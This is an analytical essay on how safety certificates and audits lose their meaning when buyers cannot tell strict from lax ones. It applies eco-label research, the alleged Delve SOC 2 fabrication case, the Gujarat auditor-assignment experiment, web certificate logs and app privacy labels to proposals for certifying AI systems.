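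The energy label may be the hardest example for AI safety certifiers to follow. The EU could rescale it because people agreed on what it measured and how, and a fridge uses the same electricity whether it is graded A+++ or C. AI safety has no agreed unit comparable to the kilowatt-hour. If every model earned the top grade on a benchmark, a certifier could raise the pass mark, but developers might have trained their models on the questions, and then a higher score would not mean a safer system. The certifier would need a new test and would have to show that it measured safety better than the old one.

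## What buyers infer from labels they do not understand

Shoppers often recognise an eco-label without knowing what a product must do to earn it. *But What Does it Mean?* (Heyes, Kapur and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2014 American survey in which 74% of respondents wrongly believed that food labelled organic contained no artificial ingredients. It also cites a 1995 Dutch study that tested people on the labels they recognised. The share with at least an adequate understanding ranged from 9% to 91% across labels.

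Labels can confuse buyers in several ways. Overload means there are too many labels to compare. Similarity means buyers mistake one label for another, as they might with the similar-looking logos of the Forest Stewardship Council and its industry-backed rival. Ambiguity means buyers recognise a label but don't know how strict its standard is. Fewer labels would reduce overload and more distinctive logos would reduce similarity, but even the only label on the market can be ambiguous.

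### The Groucho effect

Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011) argue in *Label Confusion* that a buyer who doesn't know a label's standard has to estimate both how good the product is and how hard the label is to get. A buyer who sees a low-emission label on a small hybrid car may well conclude that the car is clean, but one who sees it on a huge SUV may conclude that the standard is easy to meet.

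Suppose an AI safety certificate is either strict, passing 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, or lax, passing every system. A buyer thinks the two are equally likely. The buyer then sees the certificate on a system from a developer with a poor reputation, and thinks only 20% of that developer's systems are safe. A strict certifier would pass such a system 26% of the time, and a lax one would pass it every time, so the buyer lowers their estimate of the chance that the certificate is strict from 50% to 21%.

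| Developer's reputation | Chance system is safe, before seeing the certificate | After, if buyer knows it is strict | After, if buyer doesn't know | Chance buyer now gives to its being strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 97% | 87% | 43% |
| Poor | 20% | 69% | 30% | 21% |

The strict certificate has a likelihood ratio of 9 and the lax one a ratio of 1. A certificate that could be either has a ratio of only 1.7, because the lax certifier accounts for most of the unsafe systems that pass.

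The developer with the poor reputation suffers most from this ambiguity. If its system is safe, a certificate that buyers knew to be strict would raise their estimate by 49 percentage points, but an ambiguous one raises it by only 10, which the developer may decide isn't worth the fee. Ambiguity therefore does the most damage to good products that people expect to be bad, which are the products that labels should help most.

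When buyers doubt one certificate holder, they also trust the others less. A buyer who has seen the certificate on the poorly regarded developer's system will put the chance that the reputable developer's certified system is safe at 83%, not 87%. As Harbaugh and colleagues point out, disreputable companies therefore have a reason to copy the labels of reputable ones, which in turn have a reason to avoid labels that disreputable companies hold. Certifiers have a reason to recruit well-regarded companies first, and TRUSTe's early members were reputable.

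### Why more labels can carry less information

Suppose a market has 100 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones, and its only certifier is strict, approving 90 of the safe systems and 10 of the unsafe ones. A certified system is then safe with probability 90%, and the certificate supplies 0.53 bits of information. A lax certifier then enters the market and certifies every system the strict one rejected. Buyers who can tell the two certificates apart lose no information, but other buyers now learn nothing from certification, because every system is certified and, as far as they can tell, has a 50% chance of being safe. Developers of safe systems also have no reason to keep paying for the harder examination.

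Harbaugh and colleagues study a more general case, in which product quality can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and so can each label's standard. Companies know the standards and choose the toughest label they can get. Buyers can't rank the labels, so any label proves only that the product meets the easiest standard on the market. If all values are equally likely and every product that qualifies for a label gets one, the average quality of a labelled product with $n$ labels on the market is

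$$\frac{n+3}{2(n+2)}$$

With one label, the buyer's estimate of the product's quality is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for an average product. The buyer's estimate of the standard falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The last two columns of the table show the percentage by which labels reduce the average squared error in buyers' estimates of quality. Harbaugh and colleagues give these figures for a single label, and the others follow from the same assumptions.

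| Labels | Average quality with a label | Average quality without | Error removed, standards unknown | Error removed, standards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 38% | 70% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 33% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 21% | 96% |
| 40 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 7% | Over 99% |

In this example, a second unknown label helps buyers slightly, but with more than four labels they learn less than they would from one. Extra labels do harm here only because buyers don't know what the labels mean, since every extra label helps buyers who know the standards.

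With 40 unknown labels, nearly every product has one, and companies pay for labels mainly to avoid looking like the very worst. But if buyers don't expect a label, a company loses little by not having one and saves the fee. For example, no major laundry detergent carried the EU's flower label. Harbaugh and colleagues think companies simply didn't bother to get it, though the standard could also have been very hard to meet.

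One remedy is to make a single label "focal", meaning that buyers expect every company to get it if it can. Buyers can then presume that a company with a different label failed to get the focal one. This makes labels more informative even if buyers never learn the exact standard. If many companies apply, buyers can also get an idea of how hard the standard is to meet from the share that succeed. A law that makes one label compulsory has much the same effect. A certifier can also rank its own labels, as the LEED scheme for buildings does with silver and gold.

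### What shoppers do in experiments

The buyers in this model reason perfectly from what they see, but real shoppers may not. Murphy-Schmehl's undergraduate thesis, *Standard Uncertainty in Socially Responsible Labeling Schemes* (2024), tested the idea in a laboratory market with 108 students. Each session had eight sellers, five buyers and five bystanders. When a buyer bought a product, bystanders lost 0, 30 or 60 points, depending on its quality. Sellers whose products met a randomly chosen standard could pay 10 points for a label. In half the sessions the buyers knew the standard.

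Buyers who chose a labelled product over a cheaper unlabelled one paid an average of 5.50 points extra when they knew the standard and 3.58 when they didn't. When they knew that the label guaranteed no harm to the bystander, they paid 10.6 extra. When the standard was strict, 66% of sellers who qualified bought the label if buyers knew the standard, but only 49% did if buyers didn't. When the standard was so lax that every seller qualified, 22% bought the label if buyers knew the standard and 30% did if buyers didn't. These results fit the theory, but they are preliminary and come from six of ten planned sessions.

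Telling shoppers what a label means doesn't always help. For *Transparency of carbon-neutral labels* (2026), Ozdemir-Oluk had 1,339 British tea drinkers choose between hypothetical boxes of tea. A plain carbon-neutral label was worth an extra 55p to them. Other participants saw a label disclosing that 95% of the claim rested on offsets, such as paying for tree planting, and only 5% on cutting the company's own emissions. They valued it at about 3p less than the plain label, with a margin of error from 28p less to 22p more. Participants valued a label with equal shares of offsets and cuts no more highly, and possibly less. The result held even among people who correctly identified what offsetting was.

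Climate experts generally regard offsets as a last resort, so the disclosure was relevant to the label's quality, but shoppers didn't act on it. Perhaps they don't share the experts' view, or perhaps the percentages meant little to them because each participant saw only one kind of carbon-neutral label and had nothing to compare it with. Similarly, a certificate that discloses a model's score on a safety test may not help a buyer who doesn't know what a good score is.

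Whether a product has a label also seems to affect what shoppers will pay more than how many labels it has or what they cover. Tebbe and von Blanckenburg (2018), in *Does willingness to pay increase with the number and strictness*, measured what 191 students would pay for 15 foods carrying up to six sustainability labels. The students generally offered more for labelled products, except for animal products, but they didn't offer more as the number of labels rose, even when the labels covered different aspects of sustainability. In the British tea experiment, organic and ethical-trade labels reduced the value of the carbon-neutral label, and the two together could make its value negative.

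Confusion may also make people distrustful. Moon, Costello and Koo (2017), in *The impact of consumer confusion from eco-labels on negative WOM*, found in a field study of food and detergents that overload, similarity and ambiguity each led to distrust, dissatisfaction and complaints to other people, partly because confusion put shoppers in a bad mood. But the study was only quasi-experimental, and a distrustful shopper may still buy the product. *Coping with greenwashed ads* reports that confusion made young Australians less willing to pay extra for certified products when environmental norms weren't on their minds, but more willing when those norms were.

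### When independent certification matters to shoppers

Shoppers who can't judge a standard can still consider whether they trust the organisation behind it. Darnall, Ji and Vázquez-Brust (2016), in *Third-Party Certification, Sponsorship and Consumers' Ecolabel Use*, analysed an online survey of 1,278 British consumers, 84.5% of those invited. Respondents said how far they trusted government, environmental groups and private companies to give them credible information about climate change, and whether each of five labels they were shown would influence what they bought.

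| Label | Sponsor | Who checks | Change in odds of using the label with more trust in business |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy label | Government | Sponsor | −19% |
| EU flower | Government | Independent auditor | −19% |
| Forest Stewardship Council | Environmental group | Independent auditor | −15% |
| Soil Association organic | Business association | Independent auditor | −19% |
| Mobius Loop (recycling symbol) | Business association | Sponsor | No significant change |

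People who trusted government more were more likely to say they would use the two government labels, even though only one of them has independent auditors. Darnall and colleagues conclude that certification makes little difference to people who already trust the sponsor. People who distrusted business were more inclined to use the organic label than people who trusted business, but no more inclined to use the Mobius Loop. The researchers attribute this difference to independent auditing, which they say overcame the distrust.

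That conclusion rests on comparing two labels that also differ in other ways. One promises organic food, while the other usually just concerns recycling. People who distrusted business also favoured the EU energy label, which has no independent auditor, so they may have liked most eco-labels more. Many shoppers may not know that a business association sponsors the organic label. The study also measured stated intentions rather than purchases.

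If the explanation is right, independent certification would matter most for AI safety labels that developers sponsor themselves. But buyers who trust a label's sponsor could overlook the lack of an independent check.

### Buyers who investigate

Buyers don't have to guess what a label means if they can look it up. In the model by Heyes and colleagues, one company's label is strict, another's is lax, and a third product has no label. Each buyer can pay a cost $k$ to learn which label is which. If the labelled products cost the same, a buyer who picks one at random will get the strict one half the time, so investigating is worthwhile if

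$$\frac{\theta\,(s_h - s_l)}{2} > k$$

where $s_h$ and $s_l$ are the strict and lax standards and $\theta$ is how much the buyer cares about the difference.

The seller with the lax label can undercut its strict rival, or match its price and hope that uninformed buyers won't know the difference. When it is easy to learn what the labels mean, so many buyers investigate that matching the price would attract few customers, and the seller does better by undercutting. Even buyers who never investigated can then tell from the price gap which label is strict. When it is hard to learn what the labels mean, both sellers charge the same price, and uninformed buyers who want a labelled product choose at random.

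Making information only slightly easier to get can increase environmental damage. If more buyers become informed, but too few to make the two sellers charge different prices, the strict seller can charge its loyal customers more, the lax seller matches the increase, and some shoppers go back to the unlabelled product. Within that range, the damage rises as information becomes easier to get.

The model assumes that certifiers never make mistakes and that buyers take a large difference in price as a sign of quality. In practice, prices may reveal less about quality. Among certified online pharmacies, for example, the more expensive ones sold medicines no more authentic than the cheaper ones did.

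### Procurement teams, insurers and regulators

Many buyers of AI safety claims are organisations with more money and expertise than an individual shopper. Harbaugh and colleagues say their model fits consumer goods better than raw materials or components, because business buyers have strong incentives to find out exactly what a standard means.

The incentive to investigate a label depends on the purchase. Suppose working out which of two AI certificates is strict takes €5,000 of staff time, and a hospital would be €200,000 better off with a strictly certified system. Investigating is worth €100,000 to the hospital on average, because a guess would be right half the time. A small shop that would be only €2,000 better off gains €1,000 on average, which is less than the investigation costs, so it won't investigate. But a procurement team making twenty purchases of that size gains €20,000 for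 the same €5,000, because it has to learn the standards only once.

The employee who handles a certificate may not share the organisation's incentive to read it. Someone whose task is to collect one from every supplier gains little by reading them. Professional purchasers found eco-labels confusing too, and near-identical security audit reports have gone unnoticed. So expertise and a good reason to read a report don't guarantee that anyone will read it.

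Insurers have a more direct reason to care, since they pay for failures. They can also learn from experience, which a single buyer can't. If 1% of strictly certified systems and 3% of laxly certified ones led to a claim each year, an insurer with 1,000 of each would expect 10 claims from the first group and 30 from the second. With 50 of each, it would expect about one claim or none from the first and one or two from the second, a difference too small to be very informative. Claims data are no help with catastrophes that have never happened. But where insurers learn which certificate is strict, a lower premium for its holders could inform buyers, much as prices do in the model by Heyes and colleagues.

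A regulator can make one certificate the one buyers look for by requiring it. But it could also make the problem worse by accepting several certificates as equivalent when they aren't. Developers with unsafe systems would then choose the one that is easiest to get, and compliance would prove only that a system met the weakest standard accepted.

Software can make reading cheaper for all these buyers. A language model can compare the criteria behind dozens of certificates, point out what each leaves untested, and flag passages that appear word for word in another company's report. This could make investigating worthwhile even for the small shop, which would gain €950 if €5,000 of work fell to €50. The argument's fourth premise, that buyers can't tell strict attestations from lax ones, would then hold for fewer buyers.

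A buyer who reads the criteria learns what a certifier should have checked, but not whether the certifier checked it. If the buyer uses software to read reports, a developer can also run that software on its own report before sending it, and rewrite the report until the software flags nothing.

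## Who pays the auditor: security reports, compliance software and the Delve case

Readers of an audit report can seldom see whether the auditor did the work it describes. The market for SOC 2 reports gives some idea of what can go wrong as a result. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on the controls a company uses to protect its customers' data, such as limits on who can log in or a plan for handling break-ins. It is probably the closest precedent for an AI safety attestation, because business customers often demand one before they buy software, they can't inspect the controls themselves, and compliance software already does much of the preparation.

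### What a SOC 2 report covers

Accountants have prepared SOC reports since 2011, under standards from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that a SOC 2 report can cover a system's security, its availability, whether it processes data correctly, and how it keeps data confidential and private. The company describes its system and lists its controls. The auditor tests the controls, reports each test and its result, and gives an overall opinion. A Type I report covers only the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

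Only a certified public accountant may carry out the examination, and the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* equates its level of assurance with that of a financial audit. The report doesn't guarantee security, because the auditor examines only the controls in its scope. Companies share the reports only with readers who know enough about the system to interpret them. This restriction makes sense because the reports are full of security details, but it means that a buyer can rarely compare an auditor's reports on different companies.

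### Faster evidence and a new middleman

Auditors used to work from dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets that clients sent them. Compliance software can connect to a client's systems and collect the evidence on a dashboard. The accountants interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy welcome this improvement. Dozens of vendors now sell such tools, and some advertise results in weeks or even hours. Fortune reported in April 2026 that one vendor, Vanta, had reached $300 million in annual recurring revenue.

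Most vendors are not accounting firms, so they can't sign the reports. Some refer their customers to a network of auditors, often small firms and sometimes ones with operations overseas. Companies have always chosen and paid their own auditors, so a strict auditor risks losing a client. Vendor referrals make this conflict of interest worse. Suppose an auditor has 300 clients who each pay $3,000. If they all came separately, being strict with one of them puts $3,000 at risk. If a single vendor sent all 300 and could send them elsewhere next year, being strict too often puts $900,000 at risk.

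The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists contract terms that can compromise an auditor who works with a compliance software vendor. The vendor may sell the software and the audit as a package and set the auditor's fee, or fix a deadline without regard to how much testing the client needs. Some contracts forbid the auditor and the vendor to disparage each other, which could stop the auditor from telling a client about a problem with the software. Others require the auditor to pay the vendor for access to the evidence. Advertising a "100% pass rate" may also break the profession's rules.

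### What DeepDelver alleged

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sold compliance software of this kind. Insight Partners' *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* announced that Delve served more than 500 companies and saved them hundreds of hours of manual work. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, the usual process takes six to twelve months and Delve promised to complete it in days. WeMoral sells whistleblowing software, and its blog post treats the allegations against Delve as fact.

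In December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's clients to say that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports had been open to the public. Delve's chief executive confirmed that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, but told clients their reports were valid. Three months later, in *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of supplying fake evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions itself. DeepDelver is the pen name of someone at a client company who worked with people at other clients. Delve denies the accusations.

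DeepDelver found the same sentence about scanning devices for threats in 493 of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports. The best-known version of this figure is that 493 of the reports were nearly identical. Analytics Drift, a small news site, described the reports as "99.8% identical", but 99.8% is the share of reports that contained the sentence. Stock sentences in the description of a system are weak evidence of fraud, since companies can reasonably start from a template.

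The test results are harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, they were identical in all 259 Type II reports, down to a missing word. In every report, the auditor could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left. If each company independently had only a 5% chance of losing a customer during the period, the probability that none did would be about one in 600,000. All 259 reports also recorded no security incidents and no significant changes of key staff.

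DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's tests, results and opinion although the client had not yet described its company. Someone had filled one row of the spreadsheet with the letter "g", apparently as a trial, and the matching file was an audit report on a company called "g". DeepDelver concludes that Delve did most of the writing:

| Part of the report | Who should write it | Who wrote it, according to DeepDelver |
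|---|---|---|
| Overall opinion | Auditor | Delve |
| Management's statement that the report is accurate | Company | Delve, for the company to sign |
| Description of the system | Company | Delve, apart from a few paragraphs and diagrams |
| List of controls | Company, often with advice | Delve |
| Tests and results | Auditor | Delve |

The alleged fabrication went beyond the reports. DeepDelver says Delve gave clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and a ready-made list of ten risks. Delve also allegedly recorded security training and background checks as complete for some employees who had done nothing.

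DeepDelver estimated that more than 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months went to one of two audit firms. Delve presented the firms as American, but DeepDelver traced them to India. An auditor's location matters little if the auditor is licensed and does the tests. The price matters more, if DeepDelver is right that a director of one firm offered a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 security management certificate for less than $2,000 together.

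Delve's own low price was another warning. Delve first quoted DeepDelver's employer $15,000 for SOC 2, but eventually charged $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack). Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, it would have paid the testers only $30 an hour. The employer signed anyway and, DeepDelver says, received only an automated scan instead of the penetration test.

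### What Delve answered

Delve said in a blog post that it had never signed an audit report, and that independent auditors reviewed the evidence and issued the reports, according to Infinity Compliance. Delve explained the overlap by saying that the controls come from fixed sets and the templates are only starting points, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve also said clients could choose their own auditors.

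The founders issued a stronger denial in a video on 3 April. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, quotes them as blaming "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor" and a smear campaign built on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context.

Fixed sets of controls would explain why reports list the same controls, but not why 259 companies had the same results. Delve may well never have signed a report, but DeepDelver accuses it of writing what the auditors signed. The better defence is that the leaked files were drafts. An auditor could start from a draft with placeholder results and replace them after testing. But DeepDelver compared the drafts with the final reports of two companies and found that only the signature had changed, and it says the same is true of the others. The auditors' working papers would settle the question, because they should show what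 each auditor tested and when.

### Investors, customers, courts and accountants

Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, cut ties with the company in early April. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, adds that Insight Partners deleted posts about its investment and then restored the main one. Delve conceded that it "grew too fast", dropped some of its auditors and offered clients free re-audits. If Delve published how many clients passed the re-audits, outsiders could tell whether the first reports had been right by luck.

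DeepDelver's employer took down the web page advertising its security and stopped using Delve. IANS, a security research firm, advised other Delve clients to reread their reports, get written confirmation that the auditors had designed and run their own tests, and withdraw any claims to customers that they could not support.

The lawsuits so far concern a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment platform. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists one, White and Beltran v. Mercor, that also names Delve as a defendant. WeMoral reports that a class action filed in Northern California on 21 April names Delve too, over "sham security audits". Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* confirms that the law firm sued over the breach in that court on that day. The claims in these complaints, like those in DeepDelver's posts, are allegations. Analytics Drift reported that no regulator had begun formal action by 4 April.

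In response to the wider problem, the accountants' institute, AICPA, warns members in *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) that business arrangements with software vendors can seriously threaten compliance with the profession's code. It has also changed its peer reviews, in which accountants inspect other firms' work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reading a single report is often not enough. Where deadlines look unreasonable or there are other signs of risk, reviewers may compare about five reports from different partners at the firm. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because nobody tailored them to the client, the work does not meet professional standards.

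### Did the software, the auditors or the buyers fail?

*The Delve Scandal* (2026), by the American law firm Jackson Lewis, says Delve is probably not typical of the industry. There is also a good argument that the case is weak evidence about honest automation, because Delve's product, by DeepDelver's account, contained hardly any. Most of its connections to other software were forms for uploading screenshots, and a script filled in company names in a stock document. An office could have done the same with a word processor thirty years ago. Better software might even have exposed the problem. DeepDelver's employer adopted a policy claiming that it managed its staff's laptops centrally, and its evidence was a screenshot of one computer's firewall settings. A tool that read the settings of every laptop would have shown that the claim was false.

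Accountants were worried about template reports before DeepDelver published anything. In February 2026, an auditor told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from some high-volume providers would differ only in the client's logo. The auditors interviewed compete with those providers, so they had a motive to complain, but their explanation doesn't assume fraud. Vendors sell speed, and an auditor who asks awkward questions makes the product slower, so even an honest vendor that sends clients to auditors has a reason to prefer undemanding ones.

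The auditors' role matters most because a careful auditor would have made the rest harmless. If Delve handed an auditor a report with the results filled in, the auditor could still have asked for the minutes of a real board meeting, found none, and refused to sign. DeepDelver says Delve told clients that none of them had ever failed an audit. If every applicant obtains a report, buyers can't use it to distinguish secure companies from insecure ones.

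DeepDelver writes that some large companies asked to see the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, though quite a few never opened the report. DeepDelver's employer could not answer these requests honestly without risking sales, and it lost several. The employer was also partly at fault, because it had adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet when Delve's software gave customers false answers.

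A buyer can catch false claims like these with a few checks. IANS advises companies to pick five to ten of their own advertised controls at random and see whether the evidence exists. DeepDelver says that more than half of the measures on its employer's security page were never implemented. If half of a supplier's claims are false, a buyer who checks five at random will find at least one false claim 97% of the time. But no buyer alone could have noticed that hundreds of companies had the same test results, which came to light only after a leak made it possible to compare the reports.

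We don't know how common such reports are elsewhere. The evidence against Delve emerged because a spreadsheet was accidentally exposed, and a vendor that kept its files private could have done the same without outsiders finding out.

### What happened when auditors stopped working for the companies they audited

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers much better evidence on the auditor's incentives. Factories there with a high potential to pollute must have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the regulator. The factory traditionally chose the auditor and negotiated the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

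| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed fee |
| Re-checks | None the auditor had to expect | Independent engineers repeated a random sample of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |

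The researchers also measured emissions at factories with ordinary audits to compare the auditors' readings with independent ones. The auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a chimney, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, but few of the independent ones did.

At least 52 of every 59 violators passed, a false-pass rate of at least 88%. Even if every factory within the limit also passed, such a factory was only about 1.1 times as likely to pass as a violator (the likelihood ratio), and the average audit gave the regulator about 0.06 bits of information about whether a factory was over the limit.

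Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, measured across several pollutants. The same reduction for particulates alone would lower the false-pass rate to about 18% and raise the likelihood ratio to more than 5, provided that auditors didn't start failing clean factories as well. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully where the factory wasn't their customer, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

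The factories then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured, compared with factories under ordinary audits. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors for the whole scheme.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the results can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the re-checks, or how much a fixed fee would achieve without either. The fixed fee may have mattered because it was meant to cover the cost of a proper audit, whereas factories shopping for a cheap one had little reason to pay that much. A price of less than $2,000 for a SOC 2 report and an ISO certificate raises the suspicion that it doesn't cover a proper audit either.

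Gujarat had two advantages that AI evaluation may lack. Engineers could re-measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, so an auditor knew that a false reading might be discovered. An AI evaluation can be re-checked this way only if the second evaluator gets access to the same version of the model. The audits were also compulsory, so a factory that disliked its new auditor couldn't go without one.

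### What the proposed remedies would fix

The AICPA's new peer reviews address auditors who sign template reports. They should work well against reports like the ones DeepDelver describes, where every copy is missing the same word. They may work less well from now on, because a language model can write 259 differently worded accounts of tests that nobody carried out. Reviewers would then have to ask for the evidence behind the tests. Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* also points out that a newly founded audit firm can sell reports before anyone has reviewed its work, and so could the people behind a discredited firm if they founded another.

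The institute is also revising what the reports contain. It has drafted new criteria for judging a company's controls, with the stated aim of making the reports more relevant and useful, and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). A second draft concerns how a company describes its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

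Better criteria can help a buyer who reads the report. For instance, requiring companies to describe their systems in more detail would make stock descriptions easier to spot. But the criteria don't determine who chooses or pays the auditor, and an auditor who tests nothing can sign a report against strict criteria as easily as against weak ones. Separate draft standards cover how accountants assess risk and gather evidence, which is closer to what allegedly went wrong. The institute had not finalized them by August 2026, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*. This is directly relevant to AI because the institute is piloting its joint AI certification with the company behind AIUC-1, as the Journal of Accountancy reports.

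The institute is also considering a quality centre that would give participating audit firms a badge. The badge would help buyers who can't judge an auditor themselves. But it would be another attestation, and buyers would learn something from it only if weak firms couldn't get it.

The proposal closest to the Gujarat reform is for AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI developers either evaluate their own systems or pick the company that does. It proposes a neutral federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee evaluators and assign them to developers. Developers who opted in would fund the system through fees. Evaluators would then have no reason to please a developer in the hope of being rehired, and no software vendor could steer hundreds of clients to the most lenient firm. Accreditation would deal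 with evaluators who are independent but don't know how to test a model.

The scheme's weak point is that joining is voluntary, so a developer with an unsafe system could stay out and buy a report from an evaluator of its choice. If most safe developers joined, staying out would count against a developer, but only with buyers who knew the difference between a clearinghouse evaluation and any other. Regulators or insurers could close this gap by accepting only clearinghouse evaluations.

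A clearinghouse would also need to re-check its evaluators' work. Evaluators who are sure of their next assignment however well they did the last one have no reason to flatter the developer, but they also have little reason to look hard for faults. In Gujarat, auditors knew an engineer might repeat their measurements, and by the second year their pay depended on the results of those checks. For AI, a second team could rerun some of the tests on the same model. The clearinghouse could also occasionally send evaluators a model with known dangerous behaviour and count how many passed it.

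## What a machine can verify and what readers take it to mean

An evaluator's work is easiest to re-check when the claim needs no judgement. Some claims about software are precise enough for any computer to confirm, so it hardly matters who paid the auditor. But readers often take such a claim to mean more than the computer confirmed, as many people did with the padlock that web browsers showed next to a site's address.

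### How the padlock lost its meaning

A web certificate lets a browser set up an encrypted connection and confirm that it has reached the domain named in the certificate, such as example.com. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates. To get the basic kind, an applicant must prove control of the domain, for instance by adding to the site a file that the authority supplies. Before 2015, applicants usually paid a fee and did much of the work by hand. That year Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, began issuing free certificates, using software that handles the whole process.

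Encryption then became normal. ISRG (2025), the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, reports that the encrypted share of web connections rose from below 30% to about 80% worldwide in roughly five years, and is now close to 95% in the United States. Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, puts the starting figure at 39%, perhaps counting from a later date, and says Let's Encrypt can't claim all the credit. Let's Encrypt now serves more than 700 million websites.

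Criminals also got certificates. dechonet's *Let's Encrypt Changed the Internet (for Better and Worse)*, a personal blog post, points out that it made little sense to pay $150 for a certificate for a fake PayPal page that would be online for three days. PhishLabs, a security company, found encryption on about a quarter of phishing sites (fake sites that steal passwords) in the third quarter of 2017, 49% a year later, and 84% at the end of 2020. By then about 80% of all connections were encrypted. Comparing sites with connections is crude, but a phishing site was probably about as likely as an honest one to show the padlock (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

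Free certificates don't explain the whole increase. Some phishers put their pages on hacked sites or hosting services that already had certificates. Browsers had also begun to warn visitors about unencrypted pages, which gave phishers another reason to encrypt theirs.

The narrow claim, that the applicant controls the domain, stayed reliable throughout. Let's Encrypt checks the domain itself and not a document about it, so an applicant who doesn't control paypal.com can't get a certificate for it, however well their software writes. A phisher who registers a lookalike domain does control that domain, so they get an accurate certificate for it, and visitors get a private connection to the phisher. When Google studied the browser lock icon in 2021, only 11% of participants correctly understood what it meant.

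Even the narrow claim that a connection is encrypted provides less information than it used to. When 30% of connections were encrypted, learning whether a particular one was encrypted provided 0.88 bits, and at 80% it provides 0.72. As with crash-test stars, the information declined because protection became more common.

Authorities also sold a more expensive certificate, called extended validation, for which they checked the legal identity of the company behind a site. Browsers showed the company's name beside the address, often in green. But two companies can have the same name. In 2017 a security researcher, Ian Carroll, registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and got a certificate in that name. Every fact in the certificate was true, but users could mistake his company for the large payments company of the same name. Chrome and Firefox removed the names from the address bar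 in 2019, after Google found that users behaved much the same without them. In 2023, Chrome replaced the lock with a neutral settings icon.

### Catching certificates that should not exist

A certificate authority can be careless, or someone can break into it. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued themselves a certificate for google.com, and someone used it to spy on people in Iran. Browsers accepted the certificate because they trusted DigiNotar.

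Google's engineers responded by designing public logs of certificates. An authority submits each certificate to several logs before issuing it, and each log's operator returns a signed promise to list it. Chrome has rejected new certificates without such promises since 2018. Anyone can search the logs, so a bank can set up an alert for certificates that name its domain, then demand that the authority revoke any the bank didn't request.

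The operator of a log can't delete or change an entry without outsiders being able to notice, because they keep copies of a hash that depends on every entry. Software computes this hash by combining the hashes of all the entries in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until only one remains. In a log of a billion certificates, about 30 hashes are enough to prove that a particular certificate is included.

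In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. A certificate authority owned by Symantec had issued it during testing. After other lapses became known, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

Public certificate logs help only after a certificate has been issued, and only if somebody checks them. A lookalike site's certificate is correct, so the logs don't show that the site is fraudulent, although security companies search them for suspicious names. Safety reports have no comparable public log. The identical test results in the SOC 2 reports that DeepDelver analysed came to light through a leak, but anyone could have found them if the reports had been in a public log.

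### App labels that developers fill in themselves

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to state on a privacy label what data an app collects and why. Google introduced similar labels in 2022. The labels were modelled on the nutrition panels on food, but developers fill them in themselves, and Apple noted in small print that it had not verified the information.

*Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (Koch, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) compared the privacy labels of 1,687 iPhone apps with the data the apps sent. The researchers put made-up personal data on the phones, opened each app without interacting with it, and recorded the traffic. At least 276 apps, or 16%, sent data that was missing from their labels. The true share was probably higher, because the researchers never logged in or used the apps. In early 2021, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler spot-checked about two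 dozen apps and found more than a dozen labels misleading or plainly wrong, though his sample was too small to show much about apps in general.

Some of these errors were probably honest, since many apps contain advertising or analytics code from other companies and the developer may not know what data it collects. But a mistaken label misleads a buyer as much as a dishonest one does.

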